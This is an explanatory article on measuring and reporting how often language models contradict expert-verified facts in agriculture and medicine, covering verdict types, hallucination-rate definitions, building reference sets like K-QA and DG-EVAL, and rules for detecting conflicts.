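# Measuring and reporting how often language models contradict verified facts in specialist fields

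## What a contradiction rate measures

A contradiction rate measures how often a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gives answers that conflict with the known facts of a specialist field. The facts come from experts or authoritative documents such as treatment guidelines, product labels and company accounts.

Agronomists recommend spraying a common liquid form of the insecticide imidacloprid at 0.5 ml per litre of water. A model that tells a farmer to use 5 ml per litre contradicts this advice. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) use these two doses as their example of a high-severity contradiction in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. Ten times the recommended rate could damage the crop, contaminate the surroundings and break safety regulations.

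### Three verdicts on a claim

The measurement compares two kinds of statement. A *claim* is a single checkable statement taken from the model's answer, here the dose of 5 ml. A *reference fact* is a statement that experts or an authoritative document have established, here the dose of 0.5 ml. Each claim gets one of three verdicts:

- *Supported*: the reference facts bear the claim out, as they would if the answer had been "half a millilitre per litre".
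- *Contradicted*: the claim and a reference fact about the same matter cannot both be true.
- *Unverifiable*: the reference facts neither support nor contradict the claim.

Many unverifiable claims are true. In another example from Singh and colleagues, the model gives the correct dose of imidacloprid and adds that the spray controls a particular pest. The reference fact covers only the dose, so the claim about the pest doesn't contradict it. An evaluator who marked that claim as an error would penalise the model for a gap in the reference.

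An *omission* is a different kind of fault, in which the answer leaves out a reference fact it should have given. Suppose the reference fact calls for 60 kg of urea per hectare, 21 days after transplanting rice, and the model only advises applying urea after transplanting. That advice is correct but of little use to the farmer. Checking the answer's claims one by one won't reveal the missing dose, because no claim contains it, so the evaluator has to look for each reference fact in the answer. An empty answer contradicts nothing, as Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) point out in *K-QA*, a test built on questions that patients sent to an online clinic.

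A reply can answer a question correctly and still contain a contradicted claim. For example, a model can choose the right option in a medical exam but say in its explanation that metformin is the first-line drug for type 1 diabetes, when it is the first-line drug for type 2. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) use this claim as their example of a contradiction. They check the explanations as well as the final answers because, they argue, clinicians also act on the stated reasoning.

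### Why specialists want the number separately

Averages hide this kind of error. Singh and colleagues collected expert answers that contain about nine facts each. If a model's answer makes nine claims, eight of them correct and one recommending a tenfold overdose, its *fact precision*, the share of its claims that match a reference fact, is 89%. An answer with eight correct claims and one harmless claim that the reference facts do not cover also scores 89%. Singh and colleagues therefore count contradictions as well as measuring fact precision and *fact recall*, the share of reference facts that an answer covers.

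*K-QA* includes a medical error that is harder to spot than a misplaced decimal point. According to a doctor's reference fact, combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with the antidepressant Zoloft may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The model answered that the two have no known major interactions. A patient has no way of noticing the mistake, and accuracy in the rest of the answer does not reduce the risk.

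One wrong fact can also undermine otherwise sound work in law and finance. A lawyer who takes a wrong filing deadline from a model can lose the case even if the rest of the memo is sound, and an analyst who copies a wrong revenue figure carries the error into every ratio computed from it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) included health, law and business among the six domains of *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, partly because work in these fields depends on precise facts.

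A model with a low contradiction rate can still cause harm. If it invents a dose for a product missing from the reference facts, the claim is classed as unverifiable, and a farmer may still spray at that dose. Reports therefore have to give the share of unverifiable claims alongside the contradiction rate, but as a separate figure. Much of the confusion over published figures comes from adding the two together.

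### What "hallucination rate" can mean

Published results usually report a "hallucination rate" rather than a "contradiction rate", and researchers disagree on what a hallucination is. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and most reported a single undifferentiated error rate. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said they had done so in their own work.

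The narrowest use of "hallucination rate" is close to the contradiction rate. *K-QA* counts only the doctors' statements that the model's answer contradicts, and scores omissions separately.

Jang and colleagues include both contradicted and unverifiable claims in their hallucination rate. When GPT-5.4-mini explained its answers to medical exam questions, an average of 4.2% of its claims were contradicted and 11.0% were unverifiable. The reported hallucination rate was 15.3% (the two figures sum to 15.2% because of rounding). Anyone who read 15.3% as the contradiction rate would overstate the contradictions more than threefold.

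The contradicted and unverifiable shares can also move in opposite directions. Jang and colleagues compared a single DeepSeek-V4.1-flash model with a panel of three copies and a moderator. The panel's contradicted share was lower (4.9% against 5.6%), but its unverifiable share was higher (17.4% against 14.7%). These are small differences from single runs on 200 questions. Still, the combined rate rose while contradictions fell, so a reader who saw only the combined rate would have wrongly concluded that the panel contradicted the reference more often.

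The same answers can produce very different rates under different criteria. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade 300 answers by Mistral-7B to general-knowledge questions against short reference answers. GPT-5.4 labelled about 99% of the answers as hallucinated when told to check whether the reference supported them, and about 59% when told to look for contradictions and false specific claims. A human annotator who applied the second criterion, using outside sources where necessary, arrived at 51%.

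The choice of grader also affects the measured rate. Given the support-based prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled only about 54% of the same answers as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that how a grader interprets an ambiguous instruction by default is part of the evaluation.

Other authors count wrong answers and do not look at individual claims. Even then the base varies:

- Jackson and colleagues take the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and report the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an *abstention*, meaning that it declined to answer. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%.
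- *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions. On that definition GPT-5's 81% becomes about 49%, since 81% of the remaining 61% of questions is roughly half of the total.
- *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical test, counts refusals among the incorrect responses and reports the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals.

Some annotators also consider tone. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) classifies a wrong answer as an error, not a hallucination, if it is given with hesitation or an admission of ignorance.

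The broadest definitions of hallucination include faults that don't involve factual errors. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, annotated 800 answers from real chatbot conversations and found hallucinations in 251 of them, or 31.4%. Only 157 of these, just under 20% of all the answers, conflicted with facts. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request. In one of these, the user asked how to make amphetamines and the model gave a general introduction to the drug, which fails to answer the question but need not contain a false claim.

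### Where the verdicts come from

The three verdicts come from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it or does neither. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) proposed a definition of contradiction for language software and sorted real examples into types. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corresponding labels were entailment, neutral and contradiction.

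Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event, a problem that Bowman and colleagues faced and that still persists. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific conflicts with a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both concern the same boat. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find hardly any contradictions except between broad universal statements. If they always assume one, even unrelated sentences count as contradictions, such as one about a judge's appointment to the Supreme Court and one about someone's sandwich. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

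A model's claim and the reference fact may not concern the same thing. The reference fact about imidacloprid specifies a formulation, 17.8 SL, but the claim of 5 ml per litre does not. Manufacturers sell the insecticide in several strengths, so the verdict "contradicted" assumes that the model meant the same product. That assumption is reasonable if the farmer asked about that product, but the evaluator must still state it, because the definition requires both statements to be "about the same matter".

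*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) compares each claim with a body of documents instead of a single sentence. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and other annotators labelled each one Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Under the annotation guidelines, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. By the same reasoning, a clinical guideline that recommends one drug does not refute the claim that a second drug also works, unless it rules the second one out.

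Later work often dropped the distinction between refuted and unknown claims. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking factual consistency, used FEVER's data but treated supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made claim-by-claim checking popular with *FActScore*, which used a similar two-way split. They had models write short biographies, broke each biography into single facts and computed the percentage that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT.

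The other 42% can't be assumed to be contradictions, as a small check by Min and colleagues shows. They examined 30 unsupported claims from the search-based system PerplexityAI. Thirteen conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia, such as one that changed a baseball player's award from pitcher of the week to pitcher of the year. They called another seven "page-level" contradictions, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something that it probably would have if it were true. The remaining ten were mostly subjective statements and annotation errors. Thirty claims are too few for a precise estimate, but fewer than half were contradicted if only conflicts with a particular sentence count.

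Tests in specialist fields went back to counting contradictions separately, using facts from experts instead of Wikipedia. For *K-QA*, doctors answered 201 patient questions and split their answers into 1,589 statements, and Manes and colleagues checked each model's reply against these statements. Singh and colleagues did much the same for farming with DG-EVAL, which compares doses, timings and instructions in a model's answer with facts that agronomists have reviewed. Jang and colleagues went back to using all three labels. If their first reference didn't settle a claim, they searched a large collection of medical texts before calling it unverifiable.

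### The steps of a measurement

A full measurement runs as follows.

1. Experts, or evaluators working from authoritative documents, write the reference facts for a set of questions.
2. The model answers the questions, and the evaluator splits each answer into claims.
3. A *detector*, which may be another model, a set of rules or a human procedure, gives each claim one of the three verdicts.
4. The evaluator counts the contradictions and divides them by a stated base: claims, answers or reference facts.
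5. People check a sample of the detector's verdicts, and the evaluator corrects the rate for the mistakes they find.
6. The evaluator compares the corrected rate with accuracy scores for the same answers.
7. Experts grade the contradictions by *severity*, meaning how much harm would follow if someone acted on the wrong claim.
8. The evaluator reports the rate together with its base, its reference facts and its uncertainty.

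A human check on the detector can change the result more than any other step, but evaluators in a hurry tend to skip it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 instances in which the detector had flagged a claim as refuted by the guidelines. Of these claims, 284 did contradict the guidelines, 235 were consistent with them, and 50 were correct according to another source and not directly contradicted by the guidelines. Counting every flag as a contradiction would have more than doubled the number of contradictions.

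## Building the set of verified facts

*K-QA* and DG-EVAL both take their reference facts from experts. In *K-QA* the experts write the answers, and in DG-EVAL they correct a model's answers.

### Doctors write the K-QA answers

*K-QA* takes its questions from K Health's online clinic and its answers from the company's own doctors. Manes and colleagues kept only questions that a doctor can answer without knowing the patient. They accepted a question about how genital herpes and HPV differ, but left out one asking whether an allergic reaction could be related to the patient's age. Answers to the second kind vary from patient to patient, so a model could disagree with the doctor without being wrong.

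The work had three stages:

| Stage | Who did it | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 201 answers | Six doctors, plus one who reviewed their work | about 400 | about $26,000 |
| Splitting the answers into 1,589 statements | Six other doctors, correcting drafts by GPT-4 | about 30 | about $2,000 |
| Marking each statement's importance | The same six doctors | about 20 | about $1,500 |

Each answer took the doctors about two hours. They could consult any reputable medical source, but Manes and colleagues barred them from using language models. This kept the answers independent of the systems tested later.

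In the second stage, the doctors changed, removed or added statements in only 6.86% of cases. This may be because GPT-4's drafts were good, but the doctors spent little more than a minute on each statement, so they could have missed some mistakes.

In the third stage they marked 892 statements as "must have", which a doctor giving advice has to tell the patient, and 697 as "nice to have". If a patient asks why ringworm itches, for example, a general fact about ringworm is only nice to have. Manes and colleagues score omissions only on the must-have statements, but they count contradictions of both kinds of statement.

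The whole set cost about $29,500, or roughly $19 per statement. Writing the answers took up nearly 90% of the money.

### Agronomists correct a model's answers for DG-EVAL

Digital Green, the organisation behind DG-EVAL, started from questions farmers had asked its chatbot. Singh and colleagues grouped similar questions and prioritised the one-fifth of question types that made up 70% of the traffic. Four experts with five to ten years' experience then read a model's answer to each question. They marked errors and gaps and wrote a corrected version, adding local details such as approved pesticides and planting dates for the Indian state of Bihar.

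Correcting an answer is quicker than writing one, but a reviewer may let a wrong dose stand if it looks plausible.

To control the quality of the answers, Singh and colleagues had two reviewers independently score 20% of them on a five-point scale for accuracy, safety and three other qualities. If the reviewers' scores differed by more than one point on any quality, a senior agronomist decided. The team also included answers it had already scored, which made up 10% of the review queue, to check whether reviewers were becoming stricter or more lenient over time.

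A series of prompts then turned the 11,966 corrected answers into 110,723 "golden facts":

1. *Grouping* merges recommendations that differ only in wording, and shrank the set by about 15%. Without this step, a model that got one dose wrong could contradict the same fact several times over.
2. *The search for conflicts* looks for facts that disagree on a dose, a date or whether to do something at all. If two reference facts give different doses for the same job, every possible answer contradicts at least one of them. Experts review the high-severity conflicts again.
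3. *Finalisation* rewrites each fact as a short statement that makes sense by itself and contains one recommendation, with its dose, timing and method.

The double review takes place before the prompts split the answers, so it can't catch splitting mistakes. Lesser conflicts don't trigger another expert review, and some may remain in the set.

### Taking facts from documents

When the facts come from documents, experts don't have to write the answers, but someone still has to turn the documents into checkable statements. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, researchers built 627 records from four European guidelines. They copied the tables and figures by hand and checked them against the originals. Each record stores its exact location in the source, so a reader can trace a contradiction to a specific table row. A practising internist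 also corrected 40 of the 160 questions.

Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, automated most of this work. They had one model write 2,882 records in Bengali from 284 official farming publications, and a second model compare each record with its source passage. The second model rejected 283 records (9.8%), which the first then rewrote. A simple script added the publisher, document and page number, so the first model could not invent a citation.

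Three agricultural experts then checked 200 of the records for missing details, such as doses, and for wrong terminology, and corrected 12. If the other 2,682 records have such faults at the same rate, about 160 of them are faulty, even though both models had passed them.

### How finely to split

The size of a fact affects how much one mistake counts. One of DG-EVAL's examples is advice to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, on moist soil. The extraction prompt splits this into five facts: the amount, the number of doses, the two dates and the state of the soil. A model that gets only the second date wrong contradicts one of the five, but it would contradict all of the advice if the evaluator had kept it as a single fact.

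Singh and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about this. They define a golden fact as one complete recommendation, and another of their examples puts the amount and the date of the first urea dose in the same statement. Anyone who copies the method should choose one rule and keep to it, because rates from sets built with different rules aren't comparable.

Facts lose their context when they are split very small. For example, the DG-EVAL prompt extracts separate facts from advice on neem oil about spraying early in the morning and repeating every seven days. Without the product's name, the fact about morning spraying could seem to conflict with correct advice to spray a different product in the evening.

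Manes and colleagues therefore ask that each statement include enough context to be judged alone, and their guidelines give rules for common cases. Advice to get yellow fever and typhoid vaccinations for a trip to Brazil becomes two statements, because a traveller needs both and a model might mention only one. A condition stays in the same statement as its consequence. For example, if a doctor's advice that medication may be necessary when lifestyle changes fail to lower blood pressure lost its condition, it could seem to say that every patient needs medication.

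### Recording several valid answers

Some questions have more than one right answer. For a diabetic patient with high blood pressure, doctors can prescribe an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two types of blood-pressure drug, but shouldn't combine them. If the reference recommended each drug in a separate statement, a model that prescribed both would match both statements and score well despite giving incorrect advice. The *K-QA* guidelines call for a single statement recommending one or the other, but not both. But GPT-4 was prompted to draft a separate claim for each option, so the doctors had to watch for such cases.

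Singh and colleagues record both organic and chemical methods where the two are equally legitimate. Their reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on whether to use organic or chemical methods or on timing that depends on local conditions. A conflict over a dose is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake than a conflict over method or timing.

Dropping disputed questions is easier, but the rate then covers less of what people ask. Reza and colleagues had three annotators match 400 farmers' questions to the official records. The researchers excluded 100 questions for which no majority agreed on the right record, though some of these may have had several valid answers. They kept all 200 of the formally worded safety questions, so the final set leans towards questions that are easier to match.

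### Storing region, date and version

Advice that is right in one place can be wrong in another. Singh and colleagues found that recommendations for rice pests differ between Bihar and western Kenya, which have different pests and regulations. They suggest keeping a shared core of agronomic facts and adding a layer for each region. Advice can also go out of date, because pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. They list keeping facts up to date among the things their system doesn't yet handle.

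The record for a reference fact needs fields for all of this. The example below uses DG-EVAL's urea fact, but the source, dates, earlier version and alternative are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Apply a first dose of 60 kg of urea per hectare |
| Context | Rice, 21 days after transplanting |
| Region | Bihar |
| Source | State rice handbook, 2025 edition, page 14 |
| Valid | From June 2025; next review June 2027 |
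| Earlier version | 50 kg per hectare, 2019 edition |
| Valid alternative | Organic schedule, fact 212 |

Suppose a model recommends 50 kg. The claim contradicts the current handbook and counts towards the contradiction rate, but it matches the earlier edition, so the model has repeated an old recommendation. A claim of 35 kg matches neither edition and may be invented. Giving the model access to the current handbook is an obvious remedy for the first error but may not help with the second. The cardiology audit attributed 37 of its 606 flagged claims to mismatches between guideline versions.

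*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build region and date into a large set of facts. Its facts come from dated snapshots of *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference that publishes separate US and international editions. A model compared the two editions of each topic and kept only substantive differences, such as a different diagnostic threshold, first-choice drug or dose limit. This filter is necessary because the editions also use different drug names and units, so a careless comparison could report a disagreement when one edition says acetaminophen and the other says paracetamol, which are the same drug.

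The result was 731 patient scenarios, each with one set of criteria for the US and one for elsewhere. Another 630 scenarios covered advice that had changed between a December 2025 snapshot and one from September 2026. When Bergamaschi and colleagues let Gemini models search the web, the share of answers that followed the updated advice rose by 4.6 percentage points, but it was still far below the share when the models were given the right guideline directly.

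Evaluators can also start from guidelines published years apart. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses one prompt to have a model judge whether an older document is the previous version of a current guideline. It uses a second prompt to extract the main recommendation from the current version and the corresponding one from its predecessor. These two recommendations fill the "statement" and "earlier version" fields.

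### The choice of source changes the score

Singh and colleagues scored GPT-4o Mini before and after training it on golden facts, using three methods that each rely on a different source. *FActScore* compares claims with Wikipedia. RAGAS, a method for evaluating search-based systems, compares an answer with the documents the system retrieved. DG-EVAL compares an answer with the experts' facts and gives an F1 score, the harmonic mean of fact recall and fact precision.

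| Score | Source | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* | Wikipedia | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RAGAS | Retrieved documents | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| DG-EVAL F1 | Expert facts | 37.2% | 51.8% |

After training, the model did slightly worse on the first two scores and clearly better on the third. Singh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the first two scores can't measure the improvement, because Wikipedia has little specialised farming knowledge and RAGAS measures agreement with retrieved documents instead of with experts. The other is that the trained model may make more claims that general sources can't verify, which would explain the fall in *FActScore*. They conclude that testing a model in a specialist field requires reference facts from that field.

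The comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. *FActScore* measures only precision, whereas F1 also rewards recall. The model's precision fell against the experts' facts, from 64.3% to 53.3%, as it did against Wikipedia, but its recall against the experts' facts almost doubled, from 26.2% to 50.3%. The trained model had also learned from facts made by the same process as the test facts, which may have helped it match their scope and phrasing.

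In a cleaner test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) took biographies written by several versions of one Llama model and checked the same claims twice with the same verifier, first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did. For the versions that wrote long answers, precision was about twenty percentage points lower when measured against Wikipedia.

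The ranking changed as well. Two of the trained versions scored below the original model with the web as the source, but above it with Wikipedia. Amatya and colleagues searched only the Wikipedia article about the person, so some of the missing support may be in other articles. Even so, they found that changing the source affected the scores more than changing the training method did.

A reference that covers few facts lowers both a model's precision and its contradiction rate, because the claims it doesn't cover count as unverifiable. An evaluator who sees very few contradictions should therefore check how many claims the reference covers before concluding that the model is safe.

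### How far to trust "verified"

Large reference works contradict themselves. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system that takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English edition. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those conflicted with another statement, which is 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence). The true share is probably higher, because CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts.

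These conflicts carry over into tests built on Wikipedia. FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, includes the claim that the first Duke of Châtellerault received the title in 1492 and labels it "supported". A table in Wikipedia gives that date, but the text gives 1515, and the duke was born in 1492. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the "supported" claims in FEVEROUS conflict with something else in Wikipedia. The detector's verdict on such a claim depends on which passage it finds first.

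An error rate of even a few per cent in the reference can distort the results, because contradictions are also rare. The medical models described earlier contradicted their reference in about 4% to 6% of claims. If 3% of reference facts were wrong and a model gave the correct version each time, those correct claims would be counted as contradictions and could make up a large part of the measured rate.

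Experts make mistakes even in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had proposed. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences, for instance by reversing cause and effect or attributing a finding to the wrong paper. The true ones were narrow statements that a cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

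Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, so they made about 56 mistakes. Of the 143 claims, 120 were false and only 23 were true, so the specialists must have accepted at least 33 false claims.

The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds. In each round, they saw the verdict and evidence of a stronger AI fact-checker, and changed their own verdict only if the evidence was better. They did not simply defer to it. In the first of these rounds, the fact-checker was wrong on 23 claims that the specialists had judged correctly, and they kept their verdict on 19 of them. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time.

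The first figure is most relevant to reference facts that summarise a body of research, and is not a general error rate for experts. Some of the claims it covers took hours to settle and required evidence from several papers, whereas checking a dose against a product label takes a minute.

High agreement between experts doesn't guarantee that their verdicts are accurate. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that a second annotator from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy.

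Existing collections contain similar errors. SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The paired abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it describes a rare variant that appeared more often in patients than in healthy people. A model that correctly mentioned this link would contradict the "verified" fact. Reference facts need to include the limits of the original finding.

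### Checks before use

Each of the following checks can reveal a fault in a reference set before it affects a published rate.

1. *Trace a random sample of facts to their sources.* A second person should be able to find the passage or expert answer behind each one, and confirm that the fact keeps its conditions, units and region.
2. *Plant errors in the review queue.* The evaluator can move a decimal point in some doses or swap two drugs, and then count how many of the changes reviewers catch. If they catch 90 out of 100, the true rate probably lies between about 83% and 94%. Huang and colleagues later showed their specialists the hidden claims, and the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the intended answers. Without that step, a badly made test question could pass for a reviewer's mistake.
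3. *Give reviewers some of their own earlier work.* About a month after the main study, Huang and colleagues had experts judge ordinary claims again, with the fact-checkers' evidence in view. The new verdicts matched the old ones 92.7% of the time.
4. *Search the set for conflicts with itself.* Every pair of conflicting facts needs a decision: one is wrong, both are valid alternatives, or they apply to different regions or dates.
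5. *Check the experts' original answers against the facts extracted from them.* There should be no contradictions. Any that appear come from a splitting mistake, a conflict inside the set or an error by the detector.
6. *Run a small pilot with real model answers.* If most claims turn out to be unverifiable, the set is too thin for the questions, and experts should add facts on the topics that the models keep raising.
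7. *Freeze the set and number the version.* Huang and colleagues publish a log of changes and tie every result to a version. They also plan a new expert review once updates have altered more than 5% of the verdicts, because many small corrections suggested by AI fact-checkers could gradually pull the reference towards those systems' own habits.

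## Splitting answers into claims and detecting conflicts

Once the reference set is frozen, the evaluator splits each answer into claims, finds the reference facts about the same matter, converts the numbers to common units and gives each claim a verdict. A mistake in any of the first three steps can produce a false contradiction, even if the detector applies its rules perfectly in the last step.

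### Splitting the answer

Much of a chatbot's answer can't be checked, so the DG-EVAL prompt leaves out greetings, opinions, repetitions of the question and disclaimers such as "please consult an expert".

Splitting an answer into claims can lose a condition, as the prompt's neem oil example shows. The original advice is to use 3 ml per litre during flowering, but the example lists "during flowering stage" as a separate fact, so the dose is no longer tied to a growth stage. If the reference gives a different dose for seedlings, a detector could report a conflict that isn't in the original sentence.

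Splitting can also turn a condition into an assertion. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied the splitting prompt from *FActScore* to doctors' replies that a model had reworded in a chatbot's style. One sentence told a patient that the doctors may recommend a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon. The resulting claims included "The tests are rare". If the tests were common, the evaluator would record a contradiction that the splitting had introduced.

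The researchers labelled the claims from three replies by hand. The FActScore prompt produced 75 claims, of which only 14 were valid. Seventeen had lost a condition or qualifier, and 21 made no sense without the surrounding text (a claim could have several faults). MedScore's own prompt, written to keep conditions, produced 39 claims, of which 28 were valid and four were incomplete. A third splitter, VeriScore, produced ten claims, nine of them valid, but it found nothing to check in 44 of the full set of 300 replies. The exact rates mean little because the labelled sample is so small and the MedScore team developed its prompt on the same collection.

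The method used to split answers into claims has a clearer effect on the final score. When Huang, DeLucia and colleagues checked the 300 replies against one collection of medical texts, the share of claims supported was 45% with FActScore, 63% with MedScore and 65% with VeriScore.

Splitting is more reliable on encyclopedic text than on advice, which is harder to split because it is full of conditions. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers, which were biographies and texts on science and geography. All but one were faithful to the answer, 397 made sense alone, and splitting missed only three claims.

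*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps conditions attached to the claim as labelled qualifiers. In one example, the core claim is "France has a population of 64.5 million", and the qualifiers are the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. The detector checks the claim and its qualifiers together and marks the part that is wrong. Applied to the neem oil advice, this method would keep "during flowering" with the dose. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two other splitters, whichever of five models was used.

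Splitting some claims makes conflict detection less accurate. Liu and colleagues also tested short claims from ClearFacts, a collection introduced in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) that supplies evidence for each claim. One model had an F1 score of 86.2% when it judged each claim whole and 85.9% with TriQua's splitting. A smaller model scored 87.6% and 83.5%, respectively. The detector rejected a claim if it rejected any piece, so each extra piece added another chance of rejection. A sensible place to stop splitting is therefore a single recommendation together with its conditions.

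### Finding the facts about the same matter

DG-EVAL's matching prompt prioritizes the same crop, then the same practice, then measurements and timing, and finally the expected outcome. The model compares meanings, so "three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days after transplanting". If its confidence in the best match is below 0.7, it returns no match.

This prompt is for measuring fact recall, and evaluators shouldn't use it to choose pairs for the contradiction check. A claim with a dose of 5 ml is a poor match for a reference fact of 0.5 ml because the claim is wrong, so filtering pairs by match could remove the errors the evaluator is looking for. Singh and colleagues use a separate prompt for contradictions. In that comparison, the claim and the fact must have the same subject, including the crop, product and growth stage, but their values can differ.

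True statements can appear to conflict when they are about different subjects. Metformin is the first-choice drug for type 2 diabetes but not for type 1, so a detector that ignores the type of diabetes will flag a contradiction between those two facts. A correct spray dose for cotton can likewise appear to contradict a reference fact about rice.

Farmers often name the crop in their question and the answer doesn't repeat it, so a claim taken from the answer may be unclear on its own. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims and the guideline quotes cited for them, allows its judge to read the question to see whom a claim is about, but not to use it as evidence.

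Extra context can also make fact-checking less accurate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. All four open models became less accurate when they saw the surrounding question and answer. Writing the crop or patient group into each claim during splitting may therefore be safer than showing the detector the whole conversation. All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, although users are most likely to act on the direct answer.

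Labels on the reference facts also help. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* compares four retrieval set-ups. The best one filtered passages by guideline and section, which removed close matches from the wrong context. The region and context fields of a farming record can be used as filters in the same way.

### Converting units and ranges

Before comparing two statements, DG-EVAL's contradiction prompt standardizes their units and breaks each statement into its subject, property, polarity (do or don't), numeric range, timing and method.

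Applying 120 kg of urea per hectare is the same rate as applying 49 kg per acre, but the two figures look like a large disagreement if the units aren't converted. Some conversions also require knowing a substance's composition. Urea is about 46% nitrogen, so "55 kg of nitrogen per hectare" describes the same application.

Rounding also causes false conflicts. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two models judged claims that other models had written from tables of data. Llama 3.3 often marked claims with rounded numbers as false, so the researchers changed its prompt to allow small differences. Most of the "false" verdicts from the other judge, Qwen3, were also due to rounding.

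### DG-EVAL's rules for a conflict

The prompt then lists seven rules, to apply in order. The first four identify contradictions:

1. *Opposite polarity.* The two statements have the same subject but say opposite things about the same property. Confidence is high.
2. *Different numbers.* Confidence is high if the ranges do not overlap, and medium if they overlap by less than 50%. It is medium to high if the quantities are more than twice apart.
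3. *Absolute against qualified advice.* "Never" or "always" conflicts with "sometimes" only if the two directly oppose each other.
4. *Opposite instructions.* "Water daily" conflicts with "avoid daily watering". Confidence is high.

The last three are exclusions:

5. *Another method for the same goal*, such as picking pests off by hand instead of vacuuming them up.
6. *Another nutrient*, such as zinc instead of iron.
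7. *Another scale*, such as manual work on a small plot and machinery on a large farm.

The levels describe how certain the conflict is, not how much harm it could do, although the tenfold imidacloprid dose in the prompt's worked example is labelled a "high-severity" contradiction.

On a strict reading of these rules, 60 kg and 62 kg count as a high-confidence contradiction, because two different single values never overlap. Anyone who adopts the rules should therefore have agronomists set a tolerance for each kind of quantity.

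The 50% overlap rule must specify which range the overlap is divided by. If the reference recommends 5 to 10 kg of zinc per hectare and the model recommends 8 to 9 kg, the overlap is 20% of the reference range but 100% of the model's range. Dividing by the model's range gives the sensible result, because every dose the model recommends is acceptable.

The exclusions should also come first. Suppose the reference recommends the insecticide dimethoate at 2 ml per litre against aphids and the model recommends neem oil at 5 ml. The second quantity is more than twice the first, so rule 2 could flag the claim before rule 5 excludes it because neem oil is a different method.

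The following cases test the rules on one reference fact, that rice should receive a first dose of 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting.

In one clear conflict, the model writes, "Give your rice 60 kg of urea per acre three weeks after transplanting." The crop, product and timing agree with the verified fact, and the number looks right, but 60 kg per acre is about 148 kg per hectare, almost two and a half times the recommended dose. Rule 2 applies, so the claim is contradicted.

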